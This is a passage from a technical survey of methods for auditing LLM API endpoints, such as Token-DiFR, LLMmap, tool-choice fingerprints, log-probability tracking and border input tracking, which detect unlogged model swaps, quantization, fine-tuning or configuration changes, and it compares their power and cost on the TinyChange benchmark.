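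To test whether fine-tuning could be detected, the researchers trained Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples, either ordinary instructions or harmful questions with answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the examples, and it had higher average power than MMD for both models and both kinds of data. It also outperformed MMD when only the temperature or top_p setting differed.

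### Replaying the service's random draws

MMD and the rank test both have to allow for the randomness of sampling. A tester who knows the random numbers the service used to sample its tokens can remove most of that randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference).

Much current serving software draws a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest total. If token *i* has logit *ℓ_i* and noise *g_i*, and the temperature is *T*, the software picks the token with the largest

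$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

With noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this gives each token exactly the probability it should have at that temperature. The noise comes from a generator that a number called a seed sets in motion, and the same seed always yields the same noise. The tester therefore sends a request with a chosen seed, runs the service's answer through the local copy, and works out which token the local copy would have drawn at each position. The score for a position is

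$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

where *t̂* is the local copy's token and *t\** the service's. It is 0 if they agree. Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the noise is 0.3 for the first and 1.1 for the second. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the local copy draws the first token. If the service returned the second, the score is 0.2, which a rounding difference between two machines might explain. Had the noise been 1.5 and 0.1, the same disagreement would score 2.4, and rounding would be a poor explanation.

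The tester caps very large scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with averages from honest runs on various machines. The graded score matters because identical models rarely produce identical text on different systems. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared services' answers with local ones for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, and found no exact matches over 100 prompts. One early disagreement can change the rest of an answer. Token-DiFR avoids this by scoring each token given the service's own preceding text, so a disagreement affects only that token's score. Between honest machines, over 98% of tokens matched.

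Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with about a million tokens per configuration. The table gives the ROC AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, when the honest runs came from two types of graphics processor. The cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some providers keep it in 8 bits to save memory.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
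| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These are strong results for quantization. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the rank test, which uses at most 3,000 tokens (100 answers of up to 30 tokens each), could not reliably detect 8-bit models, whereas Token-DiFR detected them reliably within a few thousand tokens. Token-DiFR still needs that many because a slightly altered model usually draws the same token as the original, and those tokens provide no direct evidence of a change.

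The temperature column is less encouraging. Even with 10,000 tokens, a tester who could tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate would do no better than chance. This is because the baseline pools outputs from two types of processor, so a small change in settings falls within the variation the tester accepts as normal. When the local copy ran on the same hardware and software as the service, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change the researchers tried. A log that recorded the hardware would therefore let outsiders run a more sensitive test.

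A simpler score, the average negative log probability of the service's tokens under the local copy, needs no seed and did detect the temperature change. However, it requires roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. A provider running a 4-bit model can also easily defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

To use Token-DiFR, the tester needs the weights, the provider's sampling code, and a service that accepts a seed with each request and turns it into noise in a known way. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, meets the last two conditions. At temperature 0 there is no noise term, so the tester needs only the weights to check whether the service chose the top token. But a check at temperature 0 can't reveal a change in how the service samples at other temperatures. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method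 on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens but requires the provider's cooperation. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer, and the tester recomputes those values locally and compares them. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with a ROC AUC above 0.999. The check confirms that the right model processed the text, but not that the model's own sampling produced it.

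### Fingerprints that name a model

An outsider can also try to identify a model by comparing its answers with a library of answers from known models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) does this with eight fixed queries. A trained classifier uses the answers to identify the model as one of 42 versions, with over 95% accuracy. Building the library takes only answers from each model, not its weights, so it can include closed models. A variant produces a numerical signature instead of a name, which lets a tester add new models later.

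Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model lies behind a chatbot, whatever its operator has wrapped around it. They look for queries with two properties. Let *d* be a distance between answers, *v* and *v′* two model versions, and *s* and *s′* two surrounding set-ups, each with its own system prompt and sampling settings. A good query *q* makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

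$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[d\big(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q), \mathrm{LLM}_{v'}(q)\big)\right] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[d\big(s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)), s'(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q))\big)\right]$$

The second condition rules out queries whose answers shift with the system prompt or temperature, but a test of a configuration log should detect those shifts too. The classifier's labels are also too coarse, because they name only the model version. That name would still be correct if a provider moved to 4-bit weights without logging it.

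Text classifiers have a similar weakness, though not by design. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 answers from each of several sources to identify the source of a text. It told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 apart 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy hardly dropped when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, and it stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the text. The traits that survive these changes are a model's vocabulary and general manner, which related models tend to share. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% for guessing. It never exceeded 60% for pairs of sampling methods applied to one model, against 50% for guessing.

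*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained the same kind of classifier to separate four open-weight models from their 8-bit versions. The experiment tried four language models as the basis for the classifier and two 8-bit formats, and all 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%. Pooling hundreds of answers can make a classifier with 60% accuracy useful, but it doesn't help when accuracy is at chance. The result is limited as evidence about fingerprints because the experiment didn't include 4-bit models, and part of the failure may be that 8-bit weights change the text very little. MMD and the rank test also had little power against most of the 8-bit models in the rank-test simulations.

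Asking the model what it is is even less reliable. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 open-weight models that gave a wrong identity, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which answered that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B, which named DeepMind. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* asked four models and their 8-bit versions identity questions 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer, and direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt said the models were Meta's LLaMA, they gave that identity in most cases. LLMmap, which includes questions about a model's training, can still use wrong answers because different versions tend to invent different ones.

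### Tool choices as a fingerprint

Many services now run agents, which act by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program, and some return tool calls but no text. *AgentProv* tests these services by recording which tool the model picks when several would do equally well. In one template, the user asks to schedule a team meeting, and the model can call *create_event*, *schedule_meeting*, *add_event* or *book_calendar_event*. The tools have identical descriptions and are listed in random order, so any preference among the names comes from the model.

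The tester sends each of 20 templates 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to the reference, and records which tool the model chooses each time. Making no tool call or a malformed one also counts as a choice. The distance between the endpoint and the reference is the one-hot MMD, which here is the sum of the squared differences in how often they chose each option. A permutation test that shuffles responses only within each template sets the cut-off for this distance. The 1,000 requests to the endpoint cost well under a dollar.

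The researchers applied the test to 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. It told apart the two models in all 630 pairs and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. MMD and the rank test also told apart all 630 pairs, so tool choices offer no advantage in detecting that one model was swapped for another.

The difference appears when the model stays the same but its system prompt changes. The researchers gave five small models each of three system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They ran *AgentProv*, MMD, the rank test and an adaptation of LLMmap on each combination. The table shows how many of the five models each method flagged as different from the original.

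| Method | Single space | Short sentence | Long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD test | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank test | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adapted LLMmap | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentProv | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*AgentProv* counts all of these as false positives, because the weights are the same. That is right if the question is whether the provider swapped the model. But the system prompt is part of the served configuration, so a complete log would record any change to it. By that standard, MMD was correct in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8, while the tool-choice test missed 14 changes.

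The tool-choice test has a similar record on quantization. Like MMD and the rank test, it accepted 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At 4 bits, MMD and the rank test rejected both models, but the tool-choice test rejected only Llama. Fine-tuning can also leave tool preferences largely unchanged. The Hermes models are fine-tuned from Llama and Mistral models, and each stayed closer to the model it came from than to the other Hermes models. Further training for step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect on one Qwen3 model, which ended up about 14 times as far from its relatives as they were from each other.

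A tester could use this insensitivity to narrow down the cause of an alarm. If the rank test rejects and the tool-choice test accepts, a swap to an unrelated model is unlikely, and a new system prompt or a change of precision is a better explanation. This inference can fail because system prompts sometimes affect tool choices too. When the researchers added instructions like those agent software uses, the tool-choice test flagged two of six unchanged models.

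### Models whose weights are closed

The rank test and Token-DiFR both require the tester to run the model, so outsiders can't use either one when the developer keeps the weights private. The log might include a hash of those weights, but an outsider has no weights to check against the hash and can't use it to compute the model's outputs.

Resellers of closed models are a partial exception, because the tester can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *AgentProv* first checked that it could tell nine OpenAI models apart in all 36 pairings, then compared OpenAI's endpoints with one reseller's and found no difference. This shows only that the two routes agree. If OpenAI had changed a model on its own servers, the reseller's version would presumably have changed too.

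A tester checking the developer's own service can compare it only with the same service at an earlier time. This comparison can detect changes, but it can't show that the log described the first configuration truthfully. A library of model signatures such as LLMmap's has the same limit, because its signature for a closed model also comes from past answers from the developer's service.

Special hardware could confirm which model is being served if the developer agreed to use it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* recommends trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify a hash of the software and weights they are running. A user could compare that hash with the one in the log. On one graphics processor running Llama-3 8B, this protection reduced total output by about 15% when the service handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64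 at once. The user would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider.

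## One-token probes for continuous monitoring

A provider can make an unlogged change at any hour and reverse it a few days later. A tester who samples an endpoint once a month will usually miss such a change, and can date a lasting one only to within a month. Checking that a log is complete therefore requires daily or even hourly tests. The MMD test uses too many tokens to run that often. With 250 answers of 50 tokens each, an hourly test would use about 110 million output tokens a year on a single endpoint.

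Two change tests avoid most of this expense by checking only the first token of each answer. Log probability tracking uses the probabilities that some services return with their text, while border input tracking uses the text alone. One token can be enough because most changes to a served configuration affect every answer. Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, and a system prompt comes before every request, so the tester doesn't have to guess which questions a change will affect.

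### Tracking log probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to estimate a probability. If a token has a 50% chance of coming first, a tester needs 2,500 answers to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point. A service that returns log probabilities gives the tester this probability with every request.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because the service processes each request alongside other customers' traffic. The tester therefore sends the letter *N* times at the start and *N* times at each later check, and compares averages. If *n* different tokens appear in the returned lists, the distance between the two sets of requests is

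$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where the two terms inside the bars are token *i*'s average log probability in the earlier and the later requests.

The service returns log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so a token may appear in some responses and not in others. Chauvin and colleagues fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that response, which is the highest value the missing token could have had. Suppose every earlier request returned −0.7 for token *A*, −1.5 for *B* and −2.5 for *C*, and every later request returned −0.8 for *A*, −1.4 for *B* and −2.8 for *D*. The later value for *C* becomes −2.8, and the earlier value for *D* becomes −2.5. The four differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the distance is their average, 0.2. If *C* had really fallen to −6, this procedure would record a fall of 0.3 instead of 3.5.

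A permutation test on the 2*N* responses then converts the distance into a p-value. The experiments used 10 requests on each side, which allow 92,378 distinct splits, so even a small sample can produce a very low p-value. The published formula calculates the p-value from the shuffles alone. An hourly monitor should also count the observed arrangement, for the reason given earlier for the MMD test.

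The distance gives every token equal weight. A token whose log probability falls from −8 to −9 contributes as much as one that falls from −0.5 to −1.5, although the first fall only lowers the token's probability from 0.03% to 0.01%. The test can pick up changes that no reader of the answers would notice, which suits a completeness check because even small changes need log entries. But because the distance uses only averages, the test is unlikely to detect a change that makes the values more variable without moving their averages. It would also miss a new default temperature or top_p setting if the service reports log probabilities at temperature 1, as the usual definition requires.

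The choice of prompt matters little. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about one percentage point better than the letter "x".

Neither log probability tracking nor border input tracking can detect a change that doesn't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without affecting how the answers begin. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, but they don't report a count. Both methods can also miss changes that affect only other kinds of input, such as OpenAI's September 2026 fix to image encoding, which should have had no effect on the answer to a single-letter prompt.

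### Which services return log probabilities

To find out how widely the method would work, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that gave valid answers, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request. These included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Fireworks AI and Azure returned log probabilities for 5 tokens, xAI for 8, and the other providers for 20.

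Providers have a reason to withhold log probabilities, because researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and to recover a model's final layer, which turns its internal values into logits. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin urges providers to return log probabilities anyway, especially for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where he sees no threat of theft. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can already compute the log probabilities by running the model.

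A provider that returns log probabilities can still obstruct the test by rejecting requests for very short outputs. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. One-token requests then returned an error. A tester could request 16 tokens and ignore the last 15, but would pay for 16 times as much output. A minimum of several hundred tokens would eliminate most of the method's cost savings.

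Providers can also run the test on their own services to find changes they haven't noticed. Chauvin and colleagues suggest making it part of providers' internal checks, which wouldn't require giving customers log probabilities.

### Why a near-tie is so sensitive

Border input tracking, or B3IT, is for services that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens have equal logits and a small change to the model raises one of them by 0.01, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.2%, and a tester would need a very large sample to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. If the two logits had started one point apart, the same change would have had no visible effect at either low temperature, because the leading token would already have appeared almost every time.

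At temperature 0, a model with a single top token always returns that token. For such a prompt, a change to the model either flips the top token or has no visible effect. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) expresses this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|P_i - Q_i\right|$$

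The total variation distance between two models' next-token distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. As the temperature falls to 0, the distance approaches 1 on prompts where the top token has flipped and 0 on all others. In measurements on compressed models, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.01 at temperature 0.25 and 1.07 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature therefore seems to add little to the average distance between two models, but it helps a tester by concentrating that distance in a few prompts, where a handful of samples can reveal it.

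Chauvin and colleagues (2026) derive a signal-to-noise ratio for small changes, which compares the shift in the first token's probabilities with the randomness of sampling. Let *v_i* be the rate at which token *i*'s logit moves as the weights change in a given direction. Their formula for the squared ratio is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{T^2}$$

where Var(*v*) is the variance of *v_i* when the model draws token *i* at temperature *T*. If only two tokens matter and the first has probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂)². The table gives the squared ratio for *v*₁ − *v*₂ = 1, first when the logits are one point apart and then when they are tied.

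| Temperature | Logits 1 apart | Logits tied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 25 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 2,500 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With a single top token, the ratio falls to 0 as the temperature approaches 0, because the chance of drawing any other token shrinks much faster than *T*². With two or more tied tokens, the variance settles at a fixed value while *T*² keeps shrinking, so the ratio grows without limit. The result holds unless the change to the weights moves all the tied logits by the same amount, which almost no possible change does.

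For a given power and false-alarm rate, the number of samples the best possible test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. Suppose a change pulls two tied logits apart by 0.1, and the tester wants 80% power with a false-alarm rate of 5%. By this approximation, the best test needs about 2,500 samples at temperature 1 and about 25 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 1, the table shows hardly any difference between a tie and a gap of one point, so border inputs offer little advantage on a service that doesn't let customers lower the temperature.

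If logits could take any real value, exact ties would practically never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and to noise in the computation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two similar logits can easily round to the same number. Noise can then change which token is chosen from one request to the next. This noise is probably essential at a temperature of exactly 0, since software that always takes the first of several tied tokens would otherwise give the same answer every time. A provider that removed the noise might therefore also remove the border inputs at temperature 0, and the tester would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

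The theory describes what happens as the temperature approaches 0, but real services don't always behave the same way at exactly 0. Chauvin counted the requests needed to find a border input on 93 endpoints. The count approached a limit as the temperature fell, but the count at exactly 0 differed from that limit. He suspects that some serving software has special rules for temperature 0, but he doesn't think they should produce such a jump. A tester can still compare answers at temperature 0 with earlier ones at 0, but shouldn't mix them with answers at 0.001.

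### Searching for border inputs

The tester can run the search without knowing the model's internals. The tester sends each prompt in a long list three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps the prompts whose responses don't all start with the same token. The prompts are very short, and most are a single token. To build the list, Chauvin and colleagues used the vocabularies of 11 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. For models with unpublished tokenizers, such as Claude, they started with the strings that most of the known tokenizers treat as one token.

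Three tries per prompt is the cheapest choice under a simple model. Suppose a share *f* of the candidates have two evenly tied tokens and the rest always give the same answer. With two tries, each candidate costs two requests and a border input reveals itself half the time, so finding one takes 4/*f* requests on average. With three tries, the tester can stop early if the first two answers differ. A border input then costs 2.5 requests on average and reveals itself three times out of four, while any other candidate costs 3 requests. The average cost of finding one border input is

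$$\frac{3(1-f) + 2.5f}{0.75f} = \frac{4}{f} - \frac{2}{3}$$

If 1% of candidates are border inputs, two tries per candidate need 400 requests per discovery, three need about 399, and four need about 456. Three tries therefore save less than one request per discovery compared with two. Four tries would be better than three only if more than three quarters of the candidates were border inputs.

Sampling each prompt three times favours the most useful prompts, those with two almost equally likely first tokens. If the two tokens are equally likely, both appear in the three samples 75% of the time, but if the split is 90 to 10, both appear only 27% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or roughly 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. One of the models, OLMo 2 7B, began every answer with the same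 token, so they had to request two tokens and use the second.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on an endpoint serving a different model are only 1.07 times those of other prompts. For endpoints that serve the same model through different providers, the ratio is 2.4. That association is real but too weak for the tester to skip a separate search on each endpoint.

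In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) criticise this need for tailored prompts and point out that the tester may have to search for new ones after every change. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of the initial search and reference sampling at less than half a cent per endpoint, but the interruption to monitoring may matter more when the aim is to check a log. If a provider makes a logged update and then an unlogged one before the tester has finished the new reference sample, the unlogged change can become part of the baseline.

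### Comparing later answers with the reference

After the search, the tester samples each chosen border input 50 times and records which first tokens the model produces. To check for changes later, the tester sends each input three more times. In the simplest version of the test, the tester reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two samples.

This strict rule is very good at detecting the most common kind of change, in which the model starts returning only one of the tied tokens. With two evenly tied tokens, the tester would miss such a change only if all 50 reference answers had shown that same token, which has probability (1/2)⁵⁰. However, the rule can't detect a shift from an even split to 70 to 30 if both tokens still appear.

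Its false alarms are a bigger problem. If *k* tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed, Chauvin and colleagues show that the probability of a false alarm with *n*₁ reference samples and *n*₂ later samples is at most

$$k\,(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2})$$

where *q* = 1 − 1/*k* is the probability that a single draw misses a particular token. For two tokens, *q* is 1/2. With 50 reference samples and three later ones, the first power is negligible and the bound is practically

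$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{4}$$

Three draws from an even two-way tie give the same token 25% of the time, and under the strict rule this counts as the other token disappearing. With three tied tokens, three draws miss at least one 78% of the time. Adding prompts makes false alarms more likely, because a mismatch on any prompt triggers an alarm. With five prompts, each a two-way tie, a check on an unchanged service would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Bringing that below 1% would take 10 later samples per prompt instead of three.

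No rule for comparing samples from a single prompt can eliminate both false alarms and missed changes. Suppose a tester takes *n* samples before and *n* after a possible change, to check whether a prompt that used to return either of two tied tokens now returns only one. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate and the probability of missing the change add up to at least 2 to the power −(*n* + 1), which is 1/16 for three samples. To do better, the tester needs more samples or more prompts.

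For their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the strict rule with the total variation distance between the reference and later answers, averaged over five prompts. One reason is that calculating a ROC AUC requires a cut-off that can be varied, and a yes-or-no rule has none. The other is that several prompts work better than one, as ten samples from each of five prompts outperformed 50 from a single prompt. The researchers settled on five prompts with three samples each.

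Averaging the distances across prompts controls false alarms. Suppose each of the five prompts had an even split between two tokens in the reference sample. If nothing has changed, three later answers to a prompt split two to one 75% of the time, which gives a distance of 1/6, and all match 25% of the time, which gives a distance of 1/2. If a change has made the model always choose the same one of the two tokens on each prompt, every distance is 1/2, and so is the mean.

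A tester who reports a change when the mean reaches 1/2 will always catch a change that settles all five ties. An unchanged service causes a false alarm only if every prompt gives three matching answers, which has probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. The strict rule, applied to the same 15 answers, gives a false alarm 76% of the time. To also catch changes that settle only four of the five ties, the tester can lower the cut-off to 0.43, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 1.6%.

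These figures assume the draws are independent. At temperature 0, the variation may come mostly from noise in the serving system, and three requests sent in quick succession may reach the same machine under the same load. Their outputs would then agree more often than independent draws would, so the tester would see more false alarms than the formula predicts. Spreading the requests over the hour should reduce this.

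### How many endpoints have border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs at temperature 0 on 131 OpenRouter endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. The first two columns below include only endpoints that answered directly or let the tester turn reasoning off. The last column adds reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Border inputs found | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts, with reasoning |
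| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 95 (73%) | 99 (76%) | 102 (78%) |
| At least five | 86 (66%) | 90 (69%) | 91 (69%) |

The second row applies to the five-prompt version of the test. The percentages describe a favourable selection of endpoints, because the researchers left out free services, expensive ones, and those that turned a single letter into more than 10 input tokens or returned more than one token. An earlier search on a different set of 93 endpoints tried up to 5,000 prompts on each and found border inputs on only 53 (57%). Many of the failures were on Qwen3 models that can reason, so the later study's special handling of reasoning models may explain part of the difference.

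The number of border inputs found seems to depend on the serving system as well as the model. The larger study found dozens for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 on several companies' endpoints, but none on DeepSeek's own. The earlier search found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint and none on Amazon's. A tester who finds no border inputs at temperature 0 can raise the temperature slightly, which makes more prompts return varied answers. But some of those prompts will have clear gaps between their top tokens and will be less sensitive to a change.

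Reasoning models are harder to test because the first token they generate is part of the reasoning, not the answer. The researchers first tried turning the reasoning off. If that failed, they allowed a reasoning budget that started at one token and doubled, up to 2,048, until the endpoint returned some text. When the service showed the reasoning, they used its first word, but each request then required extra tokens. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock, for OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, hid the reasoning, so the tester can't see the first token. The visible answer comes after a long hidden text in which any near-tie between tokens could have changed what followed, so the answer's first word no longer isolates a single choice between tied tokens.

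Only two of the 131 endpoints failed for this reason, but the selection favoured cheap services that could return a single token. The most capable closed models may be harder to test this way. On GPT-6 Astra, for instance, a tester can't track log probabilities or lower the temperature to magnify small differences between nearly tied tokens.

A monitor can still work on such services if it collects more answers. Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, sends the same fixed set of prompts to every endpoint and makes 800 short requests per check, compared with 15 for border input tracking. It converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers, using a fixed table in which tokens have numerical coordinates. If *X* and *X′* are coordinates from the earlier sample and *Y* and *Y′* from the later one, the distance for each prompt is

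$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Like the MMD, this compares differences between the samples with differences within them. The monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. For reasoning models, it discards the reasoning and takes the first token of the visible answer. The token limit has to leave room for both the reasoning and the answer, because some models return an empty answer if the limit is too low. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on short multiple-choice answers that needs only 250 requests, but it is an identity test and requires a trusted endpoint for comparison.

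## Which changes are caught, and at what cost

To compare these tests fairly, researchers have to run them on the same models with the same known changes. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this purpose, called TinyChange. It takes an open-weight model and makes 58 altered copies of it, using four kinds of change:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, in 1 to 512 steps with one training example per step.
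- Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, takes the same number of steps but trains only a small add-on to the weights.
- Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, from about 0.1% to all of them, either at random or starting with the smallest.
- Noise adds a random number to every weight, with a standard deviation from about 0.00003 to 1.

The training examples are real conversations with GPT-4. Many models already write similarly to GPT-4, so training on these conversations changes them only subtly. Chauvin and colleagues expect most updates to production models to be subtle too. TinyChange doesn't include quantized copies or changes to system prompts, sampling settings or serving software, so evidence on those has to come from other experiments.

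### The first comparison

The 2025 study applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered copies. It compared log probability tracking with the MMD test and with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The quiz method measures how far the share of correct answers to each question has moved, then averages these differences. Each method used ten answers per prompt from the original and ten from the altered copy.

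| Method | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the quiz overlap widely, so the two methods differ most clearly in price. Most of the quiz's cost comes from its long questions.

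The costs assume hourly sampling at the study's GPT-4.1 prices, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, but they cover only part of a test each hour. A full log probability test costs about $0.00032, or $2.84 a year if run hourly. The published $0.14 a year is a twentieth of that, the price of a single request per hour, and the other two figures work out the same way. At that rate, a tester needs ten hours to collect ten new answers per prompt. If the provider changes the model during those hours, the sample will mix answers from before and after the change. *You've Changed* (2025), which looks for changes in the linguistic features of longer texts, raises the same problem for its own method. Collecting ten new answers per prompt every hour would cost ten times the published figures, or about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking, $3,300 for the quiz and $1,500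 for MMD.

The average ROC AUC doesn't show how well a method detects any particular change. A test that detected 80% of the altered copies perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would average 0.9. Results for graded changes are more informative. In the pruning experiment, MMD reached 0.9 reliably only when at least half the weights were removed. The quiz did so with one weight in 16 removed, and log probability tracking with one in 1,024, the smallest amount tried.

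### Why MMD scored higher in the second comparison

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues extended TinyChange to nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and a wider range of changes. Fine-tuning ran for up to 4,096 steps, pruning started at about one weight in a million, and noise started at about a billionth. Border input tracking, with five prompts and three answers to each, reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. MMD at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year.

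MMD scored 0.670 in the first study and 0.88 in the second, where it cost less than half as much, but the studies used different settings. The first followed the original design, with 50-token answers at temperature 1. The second tried many settings, including temperature 0, and used 50 reference answers per prompt instead of 10. It also limited MMD's answers to five tokens for its results on individual kinds of change.

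Temperature is probably the main reason. At temperature 0, random sampling no longer hides small changes, and MMD works much like border input tracking, except that its prompts aren't chosen for near-ties. Temperature may also explain why the quiz did better than MMD in the first study, since the quiz ran at 0.1. In the second study, MMD was better than the quiz at detecting fine-tuning.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because an average over altered copies depends on which copies the benchmark includes. Some of the smallest changes may barely alter the model. In bfloat16, the number format used in the first study, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding a billionth to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged.

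If MMD's prompts were about 58 tokens each, as in the first study, $2.20 a year would buy roughly one five-token answer per hour, while border input tracking gets 15. Much of border input tracking's advantage over MMD's 0.61 at that price would therefore come from its very short prompts. The second study's claim that border input tracking is 30 times cheaper than the best black-box alternative is based on comparing $2.20 with the $67 at which MMD nearly matches it.

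Border input tracking was nearly as accurate as log probability tracking, and scored 0.87 even on copies fine-tuned for a single step. Its $2.20 price covers a complete check every hour, so the comparable price for log probability tracking is $1.40, not $0.14. A tester loses little by not having log probabilities if the service allows low temperatures and has border inputs.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning is harder to detect

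All three methods in the first study had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix independently. LoRA keeps the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8, the setting in TinyChange, adjusts 16,000.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) used the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to measure how much each method changed the weights of Qwen2.5 0.5B.

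| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 | 250 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA moved the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

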